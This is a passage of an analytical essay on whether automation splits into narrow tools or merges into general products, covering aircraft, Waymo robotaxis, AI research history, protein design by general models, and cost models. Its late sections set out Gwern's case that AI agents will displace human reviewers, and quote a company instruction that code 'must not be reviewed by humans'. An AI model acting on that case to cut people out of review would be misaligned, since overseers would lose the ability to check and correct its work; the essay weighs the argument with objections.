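The results also apply only to the places where Waymo drives. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the data come from pre-mapped urban roads, and the human benchmarks leave out freeways. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) quotes Bloomberg estimates that Waymo's service areas in twelve American metropolitan regions cover about 3,900 square kilometres in total, about two and a half times the size of Greater London. In October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

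Roads inside these areas can change after Waymo has mapped them. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Waymo had already stopped using freeways and did not return to them until the end of July. In November it recalled 4,488 cars after robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, says the cars are staying off freeways until Waymo has a permanent fix.

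A closed lane is the kind of problem McCarthy had in mind, because the car has to notice that the road differs from the one it was prepared for. A human driver can usually understand a row of cones in an unfamiliar place. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting new situations they have "no script to handle". Eleven entries are few for a service with millions of rides, but they were enough for it to stop using a whole class of road.

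When a driverless car cannot handle a situation, it can stop and request help from a remote worker. According to Hubbard, this happened 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles. Waymo says the worker gives advice while the car still does the driving. This makes the help different from a 1X employee guiding a household robot through a chore, so nearly all of the journey should count as automated.

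### One job or a whole driver?

A driverless taxi is difficult to classify because it fully replaces a human driver for the length of a trip but cannot do anything else a driver could, such as help with a suitcase, change a wheel or take a van to another city. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Waymo's generality at only 2 out of 5 for this reason, despite its high autonomy.

A general machine could get into any car and drive it. DARPA's 2015 Robotics Challenge set robots, most of them humanoid, eight tasks, including driving a small utility vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Several managed the drive, slowly and with people supervising by radio. Waymo's taxi is a narrower tool than those robots, and it has been far more useful.

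But the scoring rules measure generality against what people were promised. The autonomous land vehicle was supposed to drive, not to carry suitcases. Asimov's 1964 essay about 2014 also predicted that people would put much effort into vehicles with "Robot-brains" that could take passengers to a chosen destination. His forecast was careful and fairly accurate, and a Waymo car does what he described. By this standard the taxi is general within its service area, since a passenger can ask for any trip there without buying or building anything.

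### The score for aircraft and cars

| Question | Aircraft | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who promised what, and by when? | DARPA planned a Pilot's Associate from 1983. | DARPA planned a vehicle that could find its own way by about 1990. |
| What first took over the work? | Autopilots, navigation equipment and automatic landing | Cruise control, anti-lock brakes, parking and lane keeping |
| How many promised tasks does the leading product cover? | Usually one or a few for each device | Nearly all of a driver's tasks, but only on permitted roads in mapped areas |
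| Who or what joins the pieces? | Pilots, with the flight management system joining some | The driver in most cars. In a taxi, software with occasional remote help |
| Did a general product later absorb the narrow ones? | Not in ordinary airline service | Driverless taxis perform all the functions together, but most cars still have separate ones. |

Aircraft support both halves of the claim. Separate devices took over the work of three crew members, and such devices still do most of the automated work in an airliner. Two pilots do the work that hasn't been automated.

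Cars meet the "narrow first" criterion, though less clearly than aircraft. Millions of drivers relied on assistance functions before 2020, but those functions handled only parts of driving and still required a driver.

Cars give mixed evidence on "narrow still". Driver assistance is far ahead by number of products in use, since tens of millions of cars have automatic braking and Waymo has only a few thousand taxis. But driverless taxis may be ahead by hours of labour replaced. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, that is about 2.2 million hours, or the work of roughly 4,300 full-time drivers. Counting only miles with a passenger, it is the work of about 2,200. A Level 2 system in a private car replaces no drivers, because somebody still has to sit behind the wheel and pay attention.

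## AI research: specialised programs and general models

AI research is the case most like AGI, because some of its founders promised something very close to it. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He had already spent several years on a program meant to solve many kinds of problem.

### The General Problem Solver

Simon developed the General Problem Solver (GPS) with his colleague Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of RAND. They had a first version in 1957, and *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described the design. GPS grew out of an earlier program that could only prove theorems in logic. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) explains that the team wanted GPS to handle a wide range of tasks and also used it to study how people think.

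GPS compared its current state with its goal, picked a difference between them, and looked in a table for an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If the operation could not be used yet, making it usable became a new goal, and the process started again. Newell and Simon's example was a father who has to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car reduces. But the car needs a new battery, so getting one becomes his new goal.

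In Newell's worked example, GPS has to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". A trace of the same problem in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows most of the steps:

1. R is on the wrong side, so GPS swaps the two halves and gets "if not P then Q, and R".
2. The first half has an "if" where the target has an "or". One rule would need the expression to be in a different form first, and GPS drops that subgoal as no easier than the goal it already has. Another rule works and gives "P or Q, and R".
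3. P and Q are in the wrong order. GPS swaps them, and the result matches the target.

The general part of GPS took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and contained nothing about any particular subject. For each class of problems, a programmer had to add what Newell called a task environment, which listed the objects, the permitted operations and the differences each operation could reduce. The 1963 version had only two complete task environments, one for logic and one for a puzzle about getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. Under the unit rule, GPS was a general platform with two narrow tools on it, because anyone with a third kind of problem had to write more of the program.

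Memory also limited GPS. Each goal took 100 to 150 words, and the computer had about 16,000 words of working space, enough for perhaps 150 goals at most before GPS had to use slower storage. Harder problems can need far more goals. If ten operations are possible at every step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps. The table of differences was supposed to rule out most of them, but for many problems nobody could write a good table. In chess, for example, it is hard to define the "difference" between a position in the middle of the game and a win.

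A later version of GPS handled eleven kinds of problem, mostly puzzles. According to a textbook passage reproduced by Taylor & Francis, GPS was the first program to separate knowledge about a problem from the strategy for solving it, but it never solved real-world problems.

### Lighthill's finding and McCarthy's reply

Lighthill's example of automatic landing was part of a broader argument against general methods. Lighthill and colleagues reported that AI programs had succeeded only when their designers used "a large quantity of detailed knowledge about the problem domain". They wrote that general problem-solving programs might interest psychologists, but that the programs' performance on actual problems "has always been disappointing".

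His best example of success was DENDRAL, a program for chemists. A mass spectrometer breaks a compound into charged fragments and measures them, and a chemist must work out which molecule could have produced them. DENDRAL listed the possible structures, with the most plausible first, using detailed information about how molecules break up. It could do this because its designers had studied that one problem very carefully.

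Lighthill found much less to praise elsewhere. Speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and reading handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". Governments had spent enormous sums on machine translation with little useful result. The best chess programs played like good amateurs at an English county club. He admired a program by Terry Winograd that could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table, but pointed out that even this slow conversation about a very small world needed a large computer and a lot of stored knowledge about blocks.

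He therefore expected AI work to become more specialised over the next 25 years, until the field broke up and each part joined the industry or science that used it. He thought highly general systems that could learn from a large body of knowledge were unrealistic before the end of the century, and he refused to speculate beyond that.

McCarthy conceded some of this. The inventors of GPS and of a later system called PLANNER had wrongly believed that any problem would fit their scheme, and had published predictions based on that belief. But he expected people to keep inventing such schemes and thought that "most likely, one of them will eventually prove adequate". He also thought Lighthill had missed why programs needed so much hand-entered knowledge. Researchers did not yet know how to represent knowledge of the world in a computer, and most believed they had to make progress on that before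 a program could acquire knowledge for itself.

The two forecasts are compatible, since McCarthy gave no date. Lighthill was right about the rest of the twentieth century, and McCarthy was probably right in the longer run. But McCarthy's colleagues were wrong to think that researchers had to work out how to represent knowledge before programs could acquire it, since language models now acquire it from text without that step.

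### Expert systems, speech, translation and vision

For the next two decades, the most useful AI programs were mostly specialised, like DENDRAL. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, used about 500 rules to recommend antibiotics. In a blind test published in 1979, specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, a better score than any of the Stanford doctors tested. But hospitals never used it routinely. XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation started using in 1980, checked that customers' orders included all the right parts, and by one estimate saved the company about $25 million a year.

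Programs like these are called expert systems. Their designers had to interview specialists, turn the answers into rules, and revise the rules whenever the facts changed, which at Digital happened with every new product. The Stanford team found it could replace MYCIN's rules with rules about something else, such as lung tests. So expert systems had a reusable general part, much as GPS did, but adding the knowledge was still most of the work. In 1984 the American researcher Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc to write down common sense. His team entered millions of statements over several decades, but Cyc never became a general problem solver.

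Speech, translation and vision developed separately, with different methods and specialists. A speech recogniser of the 1990s combined a statistical model of sounds with estimates of which words tend to follow each other. Translation programs relied on dictionaries and grammar rules, and later on statistics from texts that people had translated. By the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical settings, to read handwritten cheques. Lighthill had been too pessimistic about handwriting, but he had predicted specialised successes like the cheque reader.

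During the 2010s, neural networks replaced the older methods in all three fields. Companies could use similar techniques in each field, but they still trained one network to recognise speech and another to translate. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same procedure, but with a separate network for each.

### How general models overtook specialised ones

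The products changed when researchers began to pretrain models, which means training one model on a broad collection of text before giving it a particular task. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts its settings to make the correct word more likely. Predicting well requires grammar, many facts and some ability to follow an argument, all of which are useful for other tasks. A pretrained model has already learned English from billions of words before it is trained to judge film reviews, so it doesn't have to learn the language from the reviews alone.

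OpenAI trained its first GPT model, released in June 2018, on about 7,000 unpublished books. The researchers then trained a separate copy a little further for each of 12 language tests, and these copies beat the previous best result on nine. Each copy did only one job, so the original model was a general platform for making narrow tools.

In 2020, GPT-3 mostly removed the need for a separate copy for each task. A user could describe a task in the prompt, perhaps with some examples, and the same model would attempt it. OpenAI tested it on translation, which Lighthill had called one of the field's most notorious disappointments. From French into English, GPT-3 scored 39.2 on a standard scale, against 35.0 for the best specialised system the researchers could find. It did worse from English into French, scoring 32.6 against 45.6, probably because most of its training text was in English.

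In 2023 a general model overtook a specialised one on a set of American medical exam questions. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model trained further on medical data, answered 86.5% of them correctly. Microsoft researchers then got 90.2% from GPT-4 without any extra medical training. They gave it similar questions as examples, had it reason through each question several times with the answer options in a different order each time, and took the most common answer. GPT-4 may also have been the stronger model to begin with, so the result doesn't show that Google's medical training was useless.

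The same thing happened in programming, as OpenAI reported in February 2025. It had trained a model specially for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, and designed a procedure for generating thousands of solutions to each problem and choosing which to submit. In the 2024 contest this system scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. A newer general model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems with the same limit on submissions, enough for a gold medal. Nobody had designed a contest procedure for o3, but it sometimes wrote a slow, simple program to check the answers of its fast one, which did part of the job of the earlier hand-designed procedure.

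Mathematics has also moved from specialised systems towards general models. In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 a version of the general Gemini model solved five of the six in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. DeepMind had given it extra mathematical training, so it was not purely general, but it was much closer to a general model than the 2024 systems were.

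Extra training on narrow data often produces a better model for a while. In 2024 OpenAI adapted a model for the legal AI company Harvey using a large amount of American case law, and lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. By May 2025 Harvey was reporting that several newer general models had overtaken its earlier system on its test of legal work. OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind, released in April 2026, scored 75.1% on a test of biological data analysis, against 73.2% for the general GPT-5.4. The next general model might close a gap that small.

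### Protein design in 2026

Protein design is a harder test for general models because specialised models are very good at it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Scientists usually design a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, in three steps, using a different specialised model for each. They pick a shape that would fit the target, find a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and check the result before making the protein in a laboratory.

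In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models could do much of the work of protein design with reasoning and ordinary code. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed binders for five human proteins. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of them, and 35 attached to their targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, notes that 18 of the 35 were for a single target and that specialised models did two of the three steps. GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, SolubleMPNN generated the sequences, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 selected the designs to make.

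GPT-6 models did more of the work in the later experiments. When OpenAI supplied a known protein structure and asked for a new sequence, 85% of the designs for one target and 62% for another attached to the target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 70% of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibodies) and 66% of 272 redesigned antibody fragments still attached to their targets. These tasks are easier than inventing a binder because the model starts from something that already works. Across all the experiments, general models did most of the design, and specialised models helped at important points.

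Comparisons on individual tasks are mixed. The last row of this table comes from *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026), and the others come from OpenAI's tests.

| Task | General model | Specialised model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designed binders that attached in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in an earlier study) |
| Designing a protein around a required feature | 43.7% (unreleased OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
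| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.38 (unreleased OpenAI model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |
| Predicting the next amino acid, compared with a shuffled protein | 45.1 points better (Claude Fable 5.2) | 32.5 points better (ProGen3-3B) |

The laboratory results in the first row come from separate studies, so the comparison is rough. But three of the five targets were the same, and GPT-6.2 got only nine of its 35 successes on those three. If OpenAI divided its designs evenly among the targets, the specialised model's lead on the shared targets is larger than its lead in the overall percentages. In the second row, the unreleased model beat RFdiffusion, but GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than it. OpenAI also warns that some scores may partly reflect memorisation, because the structures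 in the tests were public.

Tu designed an experiment to avoid that problem. It used 668 proteins from families of microbes about which scientists had written almost nothing. Each model saw the beginning of a protein and had to predict the next amino acid, then tried again with the same amino acids in a random order. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones. GPT and Gemini models scored almost the same on both. Claude also did better on families with more known members. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained the latest Claude models on large numbers of protein sequences.

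So a general model can beat the specialists here partly because its makers gave it the specialists' data. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang criticizes talk of the "death of specialized models" on similar grounds. This is a good objection to the idea that a general model can work out biology from ordinary text. It matters less for the historical test, because a scientist who uses Claude still gets protein prediction and many other things from one product. But it suggests that general models may have trouble in fields where the useful data is private or nobody has collected it.

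Anthropic got better laboratory results than OpenAI by having a general model use specialised ones. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, Claude found binders for 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of its designs attached to their targets. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, lists at least seven specialised models that Claude ran, and notes that Claude had about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of instructions on how to run such a project. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, gives most of the credit to ESMFold2, which the instructions told Claude to use for scoring designs. The research organisation Biohub (2026) had released ESMFold2 only in May.

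Claude joined the pieces, a job that used to take a specialist weeks or months for each target. Anthropic allowed up to $10,000 of computing per target. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how another general model then rewrote the code of more than 30 specialised biology models in under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average. General models can therefore keep specialised ones in use for longer by making them cheaper and easier to run.

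OpenAI has also moved in the opposite direction, from general to specialised. In 2025 it made GPT-4b micro, a small model related to its general ones and trained further on proteins, and used it with the company Retro Biosciences to redesign proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* reports that larger models and more data improved results predictably, as they do for language. OpenAI built this narrow tool using methods it had developed for general models.

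### The case for small models

The strongest argument for narrow AI is about cost. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue that most steps an AI agent takes are repetitive and need very little of a large model's ability. An agent that processes invoices, for example, may extract the same five fields thousands of times a day. The paper defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

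Small models are also easier to adapt. A company can record the requests its agent sends to a large model, group the similar ones, and train a small model to handle each group, sometimes in a few hours on one graphics processor. Further training can teach a model to answer in exactly the format the rest of the software expects. A large model that occasionally uses a different format may cause an error even if its answer is correct. Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models could take over between 40% and 70% of the requests in three open-source agents.

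The saving would be substantial but limited. Suppose every request costs the same and a company sends 60% of them to a model that is 20 times cheaper. Its bill falls to 43% of what it was, and almost all of that is for the large model, so making the small model even cheaper would hardly help. A company with a dozen specialised models also has to keep computers available for each, and some will sit idle, whereas one large model can take every request.

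Belcak and colleagues discuss the further objection that a large model usually understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. This matters most when a request is unusual. For example, a small model that has learned a few standard invoice layouts may fail on an unfamiliar one that a large model would handle with little difficulty. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that agrees with most of the cost argument, recommends keeping large models for long documents, difficult reasoning and decisions that affect safety. OpenAI's decision to send the easier tasks of its Dots agents to smaller models suggests that companies are already mixing the two.

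Users would not necessarily get a bundle of narrow tools as a result. Most small language models are themselves pretrained on broad text, and they become narrow only if a company adapts them to one task. Some of the best were trained on the answers of a larger general model. Under the unit rule, an agent that divides its work among ten small models is still one general product. The cost argument is a persuasive reason to expect small models inside AI systems, but it is much weaker evidence about what people will buy.

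### The score for AI research

Lighthill's survey lists tasks that AI researchers were trying to automate in 1972: reading handwriting, recognising and producing speech, translation, proving theorems, finding information, analysing chemical structures, general problem solving, designing and assembling products, packing containers, and acting in hostile environments.

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
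| Who promised what, and by when? | Simon predicted machines that could do any human work by 1985. Some of Lighthill's correspondents expected "an all-purpose intelligence" in the 1980s. |
| What first took over the work? | Expert systems, and separate programs for speech, translation, handwriting and games |
| How many promised tasks does the leading product cover? | Most of the tasks on Lighthill's list that don't require a body |
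| Who or what joins the pieces? | Engineers at first. Now it is often a general model, which may call specialised ones. |
| Did a general product later absorb the narrow ones? | Yes for most work with language, mathematics and code, and partly for science |

AI research counts as "narrow first". The General Problem Solver (GPS) came before most of the specialised programs, but it never took over any work that customers needed done.

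AI research scores no on "narrow still", with some uncertainty. One general model can now translate a letter, transcribe a recording, prove a theorem and write a program, and people no longer need a separate tool for most of these jobs. Narrow AI still does a great deal of other work, such as blocking spam, detecting card fraud and choosing which videos to recommend, and it might be ahead if we counted products in use. But few of those jobs are on Lighthill's list, and much of the work is sorting that nobody would have paid people to do by hand on that scale. Nobody seems to have counted the hours of labour that either kind of AI replaces.

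Narrow programs led while people had to supply the knowledge by hand, because doing so was easier for one subject than for all of them. Pretraining ended that lead by letting one model learn about thousands of subjects from the same text. The specialised models that still outperform general ones, such as ESMFold2, mostly learn from data that ordinary text doesn't contain. A general model can already run ESMFold2 for a scientist who has never used it.

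## Why automation splits into narrow tools or combines into general ones

Narrow tools came first in all five cases. General products later took over most of the automated work in only two of them, personal devices and AI research. The cost of giving a general machine one more task explains much of the difference.

### A break-even model

Suppose someone wants to automate n tasks. If a narrow tool for one task costs c, separate tools for all of them cost n × c. A general machine costs F up front, plus an adaptation cost of a for each task, for a total of F + n × a. The general machine is cheaper once n is greater than F/(c − a). If adapting it to a task costs as much as building a narrow tool, it is never cheaper.

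Suppose a general machine has a fixed cost (F) of 100 plus a cost (a) of 2 per task, while a separate tool for each task costs 10 (c). The break-even point is 100/(10 − 2), or 12.5 tasks. For 20 tasks, the general machine costs 140 and separate tools cost 200.

Suppose that ten of the 20 tasks already have machines. Automating the other ten would cost 120 with a general machine and 100 with narrow tools, so nobody builds the general machine, even though it would have been cheaper if everyone had started with it. Even eight existing tools would prevent it from being built, because the 12 remaining tasks are just below the break-even point. The problem is similar for a robot maid in a house that already has a washing machine, a vacuum cleaner and a dishwasher.

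However, people tend to automate the easiest tasks first, so narrow tools for the remaining ones may be expensive. If each cost 15 instead of 10, ten of them would cost 150, and the general machine would be cheaper at 120. Folding and tidying may be such tasks, since no common appliance does either, but they are also hard for general robots. If adapting the general machine cost 6 per task, its total would rise to 160, and it would again be more expensive than the narrow tools.

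Foundation models could make the costs much more lopsided. In a hypothetical example from the debate about them, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, while creating general intelligence costs $999 billion, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but the general approach is cheaper from the second task onwards. For 100 tasks, it costs about $1.1 trillion, compared with $100 trillion for separate systems. In that case, very little automation would happen until someone had spent the $999 billion, and then a great deal could happen quickly.

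In that example, adaptation costs a thousandth as much as a separate system. By contrast, giving a factory robot arm a new job could cost more than the arm itself, according to the estimate in the factories section.

### What favours narrow tools

People can make a task much easier for a machine by changing the place where it works. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011), the philosopher Luciano Floridi called this "enveloping", after the robotics term for the space a robot can reach. A dishwasher comes with its own envelope, and factories build envelopes around their robots. Floridi thought this was also happening outdoors, and that driverless vehicles were improving because their surroundings suited them better, without any real progress towards machine intelligence. He was partly right, since Waymo's cars depend on detailed maps, but they also have to respond to whatever is on the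 road that day.

In the model, preparing the environment lowers c. It helps a general machine less, because a box designed for plates is no use for shirts, and preparing a different place for every task would raise a. Humanoids are an attempt to avoid that cost. Floridi also warned that people might have to adjust to their machines. People already do this in a small way when they choose plates because they are dishwasher-safe.

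Reliability also favours narrow machines for most physical work. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) gives the arithmetic for a 20-step task in which every step must succeed. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. A robot that handles each item correctly 99% of the time would therefore make at least one mistake on about one in five tables of 20 items. A machine with one job in a prepared place has fewer ways to fail, and its maker can test more of them. Mistakes with physical objects can also be permanent, since the robot can't try again with a plate it has broken.

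In software, the same arithmetic can favour a larger, more general model. Suppose the 95% model uses a tenth as much energy per step as the 99% model. Counting repeated attempts, it uses about a quarter as much energy per completed 20-step task. But on tasks longer than about 56 steps, the larger model uses less. Siraj and Barbati tested this with 15 models on two artificial tasks. At 20 steps, a model with 3 billion parameters used a tenth as much energy per completed task as one with 27 billion. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion.

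The comparison was between small and large models rather than narrow and general ones, and a small model trained well for one task might be more reliable than a large one. The simple calculation also assumes that one mistake ruins the whole attempt, so an agent that corrects its mistakes would do better than it predicts.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly for narrow systems, on the grounds that a system usually gains more by concentrating on one task than by using some of its capacity for unrelated ones. It also points out that some general models already send each request to a specialised subset of their parameters. But users of those models still have one general product, and o3's result in the programming contest suggests that training on other tasks isn't always wasted.

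Cheap components also help narrow tools, as electric motors did once they were cheap enough to build into every appliance. Small AI models might likewise become cheap enough to build into many narrow tools. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) cites a survey of 70 small open-source models, which found that they increasingly match larger ones in reasoning, mathematics and coding.

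*Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for computer vision. Its method trains a separate model for each place where the model will work, so the computation needed for training rises with the number of places. But a small specialist can outperform a larger general model in its own place while running about four times as fast. If the general model uses 4 units of computation each time it runs and the specialist uses 1, a specialist that takes 3 million units to train will have saved that much after a million uses. A camera system that runs all day might reach a million uses quickly, but a model for a rarely used room might never reach it.

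The break-even point also depends on how fast the general technology is improving, because a buyer can wait for the next version instead of paying for something specialised. By one estimate, a specialised chip that ran 100 times faster than a general-purpose processor had to sell about 83,000 units to justify its cost when general-purpose processors were improving by 48% a year, but only 15,000 when improvement slowed to 8% a year. General AI models have been improving quickly, which makes this a bad time to invest in a specialised model that the next general one may overtake. If progress slowed, specialised models would become a better investment.

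Finally, customers usually pay for one task at a time. In the first example, a company can start selling a narrow tool after spending 10, whereas the maker of the general machine has to spend 102 before it can sell anything. Each narrow tool that succeeds in the meantime also removes a task from the general machine's market. The result can be 20 separate tools that cost 200 in total, although nobody would have chosen to spend 60 more than the general machine would have cost. Investors can prevent this by paying F in advance, but only if they believe that enough tasks will remain to be automated when the machine is ready.

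### What favours general products

A general product can spread its fixed costs over many tasks. A language model, for example, learns English once, in pretraining, and uses it for many tasks. Robots have had fewer costs that could be shared this way, but the Toyota Research Institute's experiments suggest that pretraining is starting to lower *a* for them too.

Software is much cheaper to copy than machines. Once a company has taught a model to fill in tax forms, millions of customers can use that ability without anyone building another machine. A robot company can copy new software to every robot it has sold, but each new customer still needs a robot. AI models cost money to run, so their copies are not quite free.

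Those running costs can favour a general model, since computers set aside for specialised models may sit idle. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* concedes that comparisons also tend to leave out the cost of setting up the computers and paying people to maintain them. It replies that newer scheduling software can share computers between models more flexibly, and that setup costs are falling. Both replies are plausible for a large company, but a small one may still prefer to rent a general model that someone else maintains.

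Separate tools also have to work together. In the example with ten tasks left, narrow tools cost 100 and the general machine costs 120. If connecting each tool to the others costs 3, the narrow tools cost 130 and the general machine becomes cheaper, provided it needs no similar connections. The same is true for any connection cost above 2 per tool. In factories, integration can cost as much as the robot, but this has not given general machines a large advantage so far because the arms need expensive integration too.

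In office work, much of the effort of connecting automated steps is the time people spend checking them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps that a firm can give to people or AI. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, finds the data, analyses it, writes a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps as a chain, the data scientist only has to check the report. The firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better, because putting a person in the middle would break the chain and add another check.

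Suppose each check takes ten minutes and AI gets each step right 95% of the time. Checking three steps separately takes about 32 minutes on average, including repeats after failures. If the AI chains the steps and only the final result is checked, the chain succeeds 86% of the time, but checking takes only about 12 minutes on average. The chain saves checking time as long as AI gets each step right more than about 58% of the time. This calculation ignores the AI's own time and assumes that the final check catches every mistake without taking any longer, which is optimistic if the AI based a report on the wrong data.

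The pattern appears in records of how people use AI. Demirer and colleagues combined data on people's use of Anthropic's models with descriptions of work processes that list the steps in the order people do them. AI did neighbouring steps more often than expected by chance, and it was more likely to do a given step where it also did the steps on either side. People used AI less in jobs where the steps suited to it were scattered. The researchers had a language model order the tasks for many occupations, but they found similar results using sequences from practitioners.

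Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, apply a similar idea to whole jobs. They argue that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest of the job. If an employer can separate them cheaply, a narrow tool can take over part of the job. If not, the tool mostly helps the worker, and only a much more general system could replace them.

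### The slow person in the loop

The independent researcher Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will eventually remove themselves from many of these processes. By "tool AI" he means a system that gives information or advice and leaves the action to a person. Google Maps is a tool when it suggests a route, whereas a driverless car is an agent. A tool AI can be very general, so his argument is mainly about agency rather than generality.

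Amdahl's law limits how much faster a process can become when only part of it speeds up. If human work takes up a fraction h of the total time, the process can become at most 1/h times as fast, even if everything else becomes instant. Suppose a task takes an hour, including 30 minutes of human review. Making the AI's half ten times faster reduces the total to 33 minutes, and making it infinitely fast reduces it to 30. To more than double the speed, someone has to shorten or remove the review. As AI gets faster, human work makes up a larger share of the remaining time.

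People may also stop being useful as supervisors. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", where people played with computer help. At first they chose most of the moves and used the computer to look for blunders. Later they chose among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Chess has clear rules and a definite winner, so this may happen much more slowly in work where people disagree about what a good result is.

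Gwern's second argument is that agency makes a system more capable. An agent can choose which examples to learn from, look things up, run experiments and spend longer on hard problems. AlphaGo first learned by predicting human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so it should be able to do at least as well as a tool. This is true only if the agent has learned when declining is the better choice.

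Software development provides some evidence for the bottleneck. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers through three generations of AI coding tools. With all three, developers recorded 180% more code changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. At a value that far below 1, extra code is a poor substitute for human work, so even unlimited code would increase releases by a limited amount.

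*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software firm that set out in June 2025 to double its developers' output with AI. The firm reached that goal in the tenth month. Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to review, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat. Perhaps the comments that reviewers stopped writing would not have prevented many serious bugs, though some problems take longer than a few months to appear.

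Developers disagree about whether to go further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Other developers insist that a person should remain accountable for every change. In the paper's survey, developers who used AI review did not report less trouble keeping up, so automating review, the slow step, may be harder than it looks.

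Gwern concedes that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents. He also mentions correlated failures, such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones at once. To show how expensive a lack of supervision can be, he gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, where faulty software lost about $440 million in under an hour in 2012 before the staff could stop it.

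Another objection is that modern models get most of their ability from predicting existing data, which requires no agency, and that the agent is only a thin layer on top. This described the chatbots of 2022 well, but it is a weaker objection now because companies have since spent much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the results. Removing people may also just reveal the next bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the main online stores but no increase in total use, and faster code review would not give customers more time to try new apps.

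Gwern's argument is also weaker evidence for general machines than for agents. A trading program can act without human approval and still do nothing but trade. The argument supports generality mainly when a person's job is to connect many different steps, because whatever replaces that person has to handle all of them. Driving is an example, since most of the saving comes only when one system does the whole job. Laundry is different, because a washing machine can run for an hour while its owner does something else.

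### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

In the 2025 RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Tobias Sytsma tried to estimate how much economic growth depends on whether automation splits into narrow tools or combines into general ones. He compared two extreme futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI is a set of narrow systems that make human workers and researchers more productive but never replace them. In Agent World, AI can do any job without supervision, and companies can create more agents by buying more computing power.

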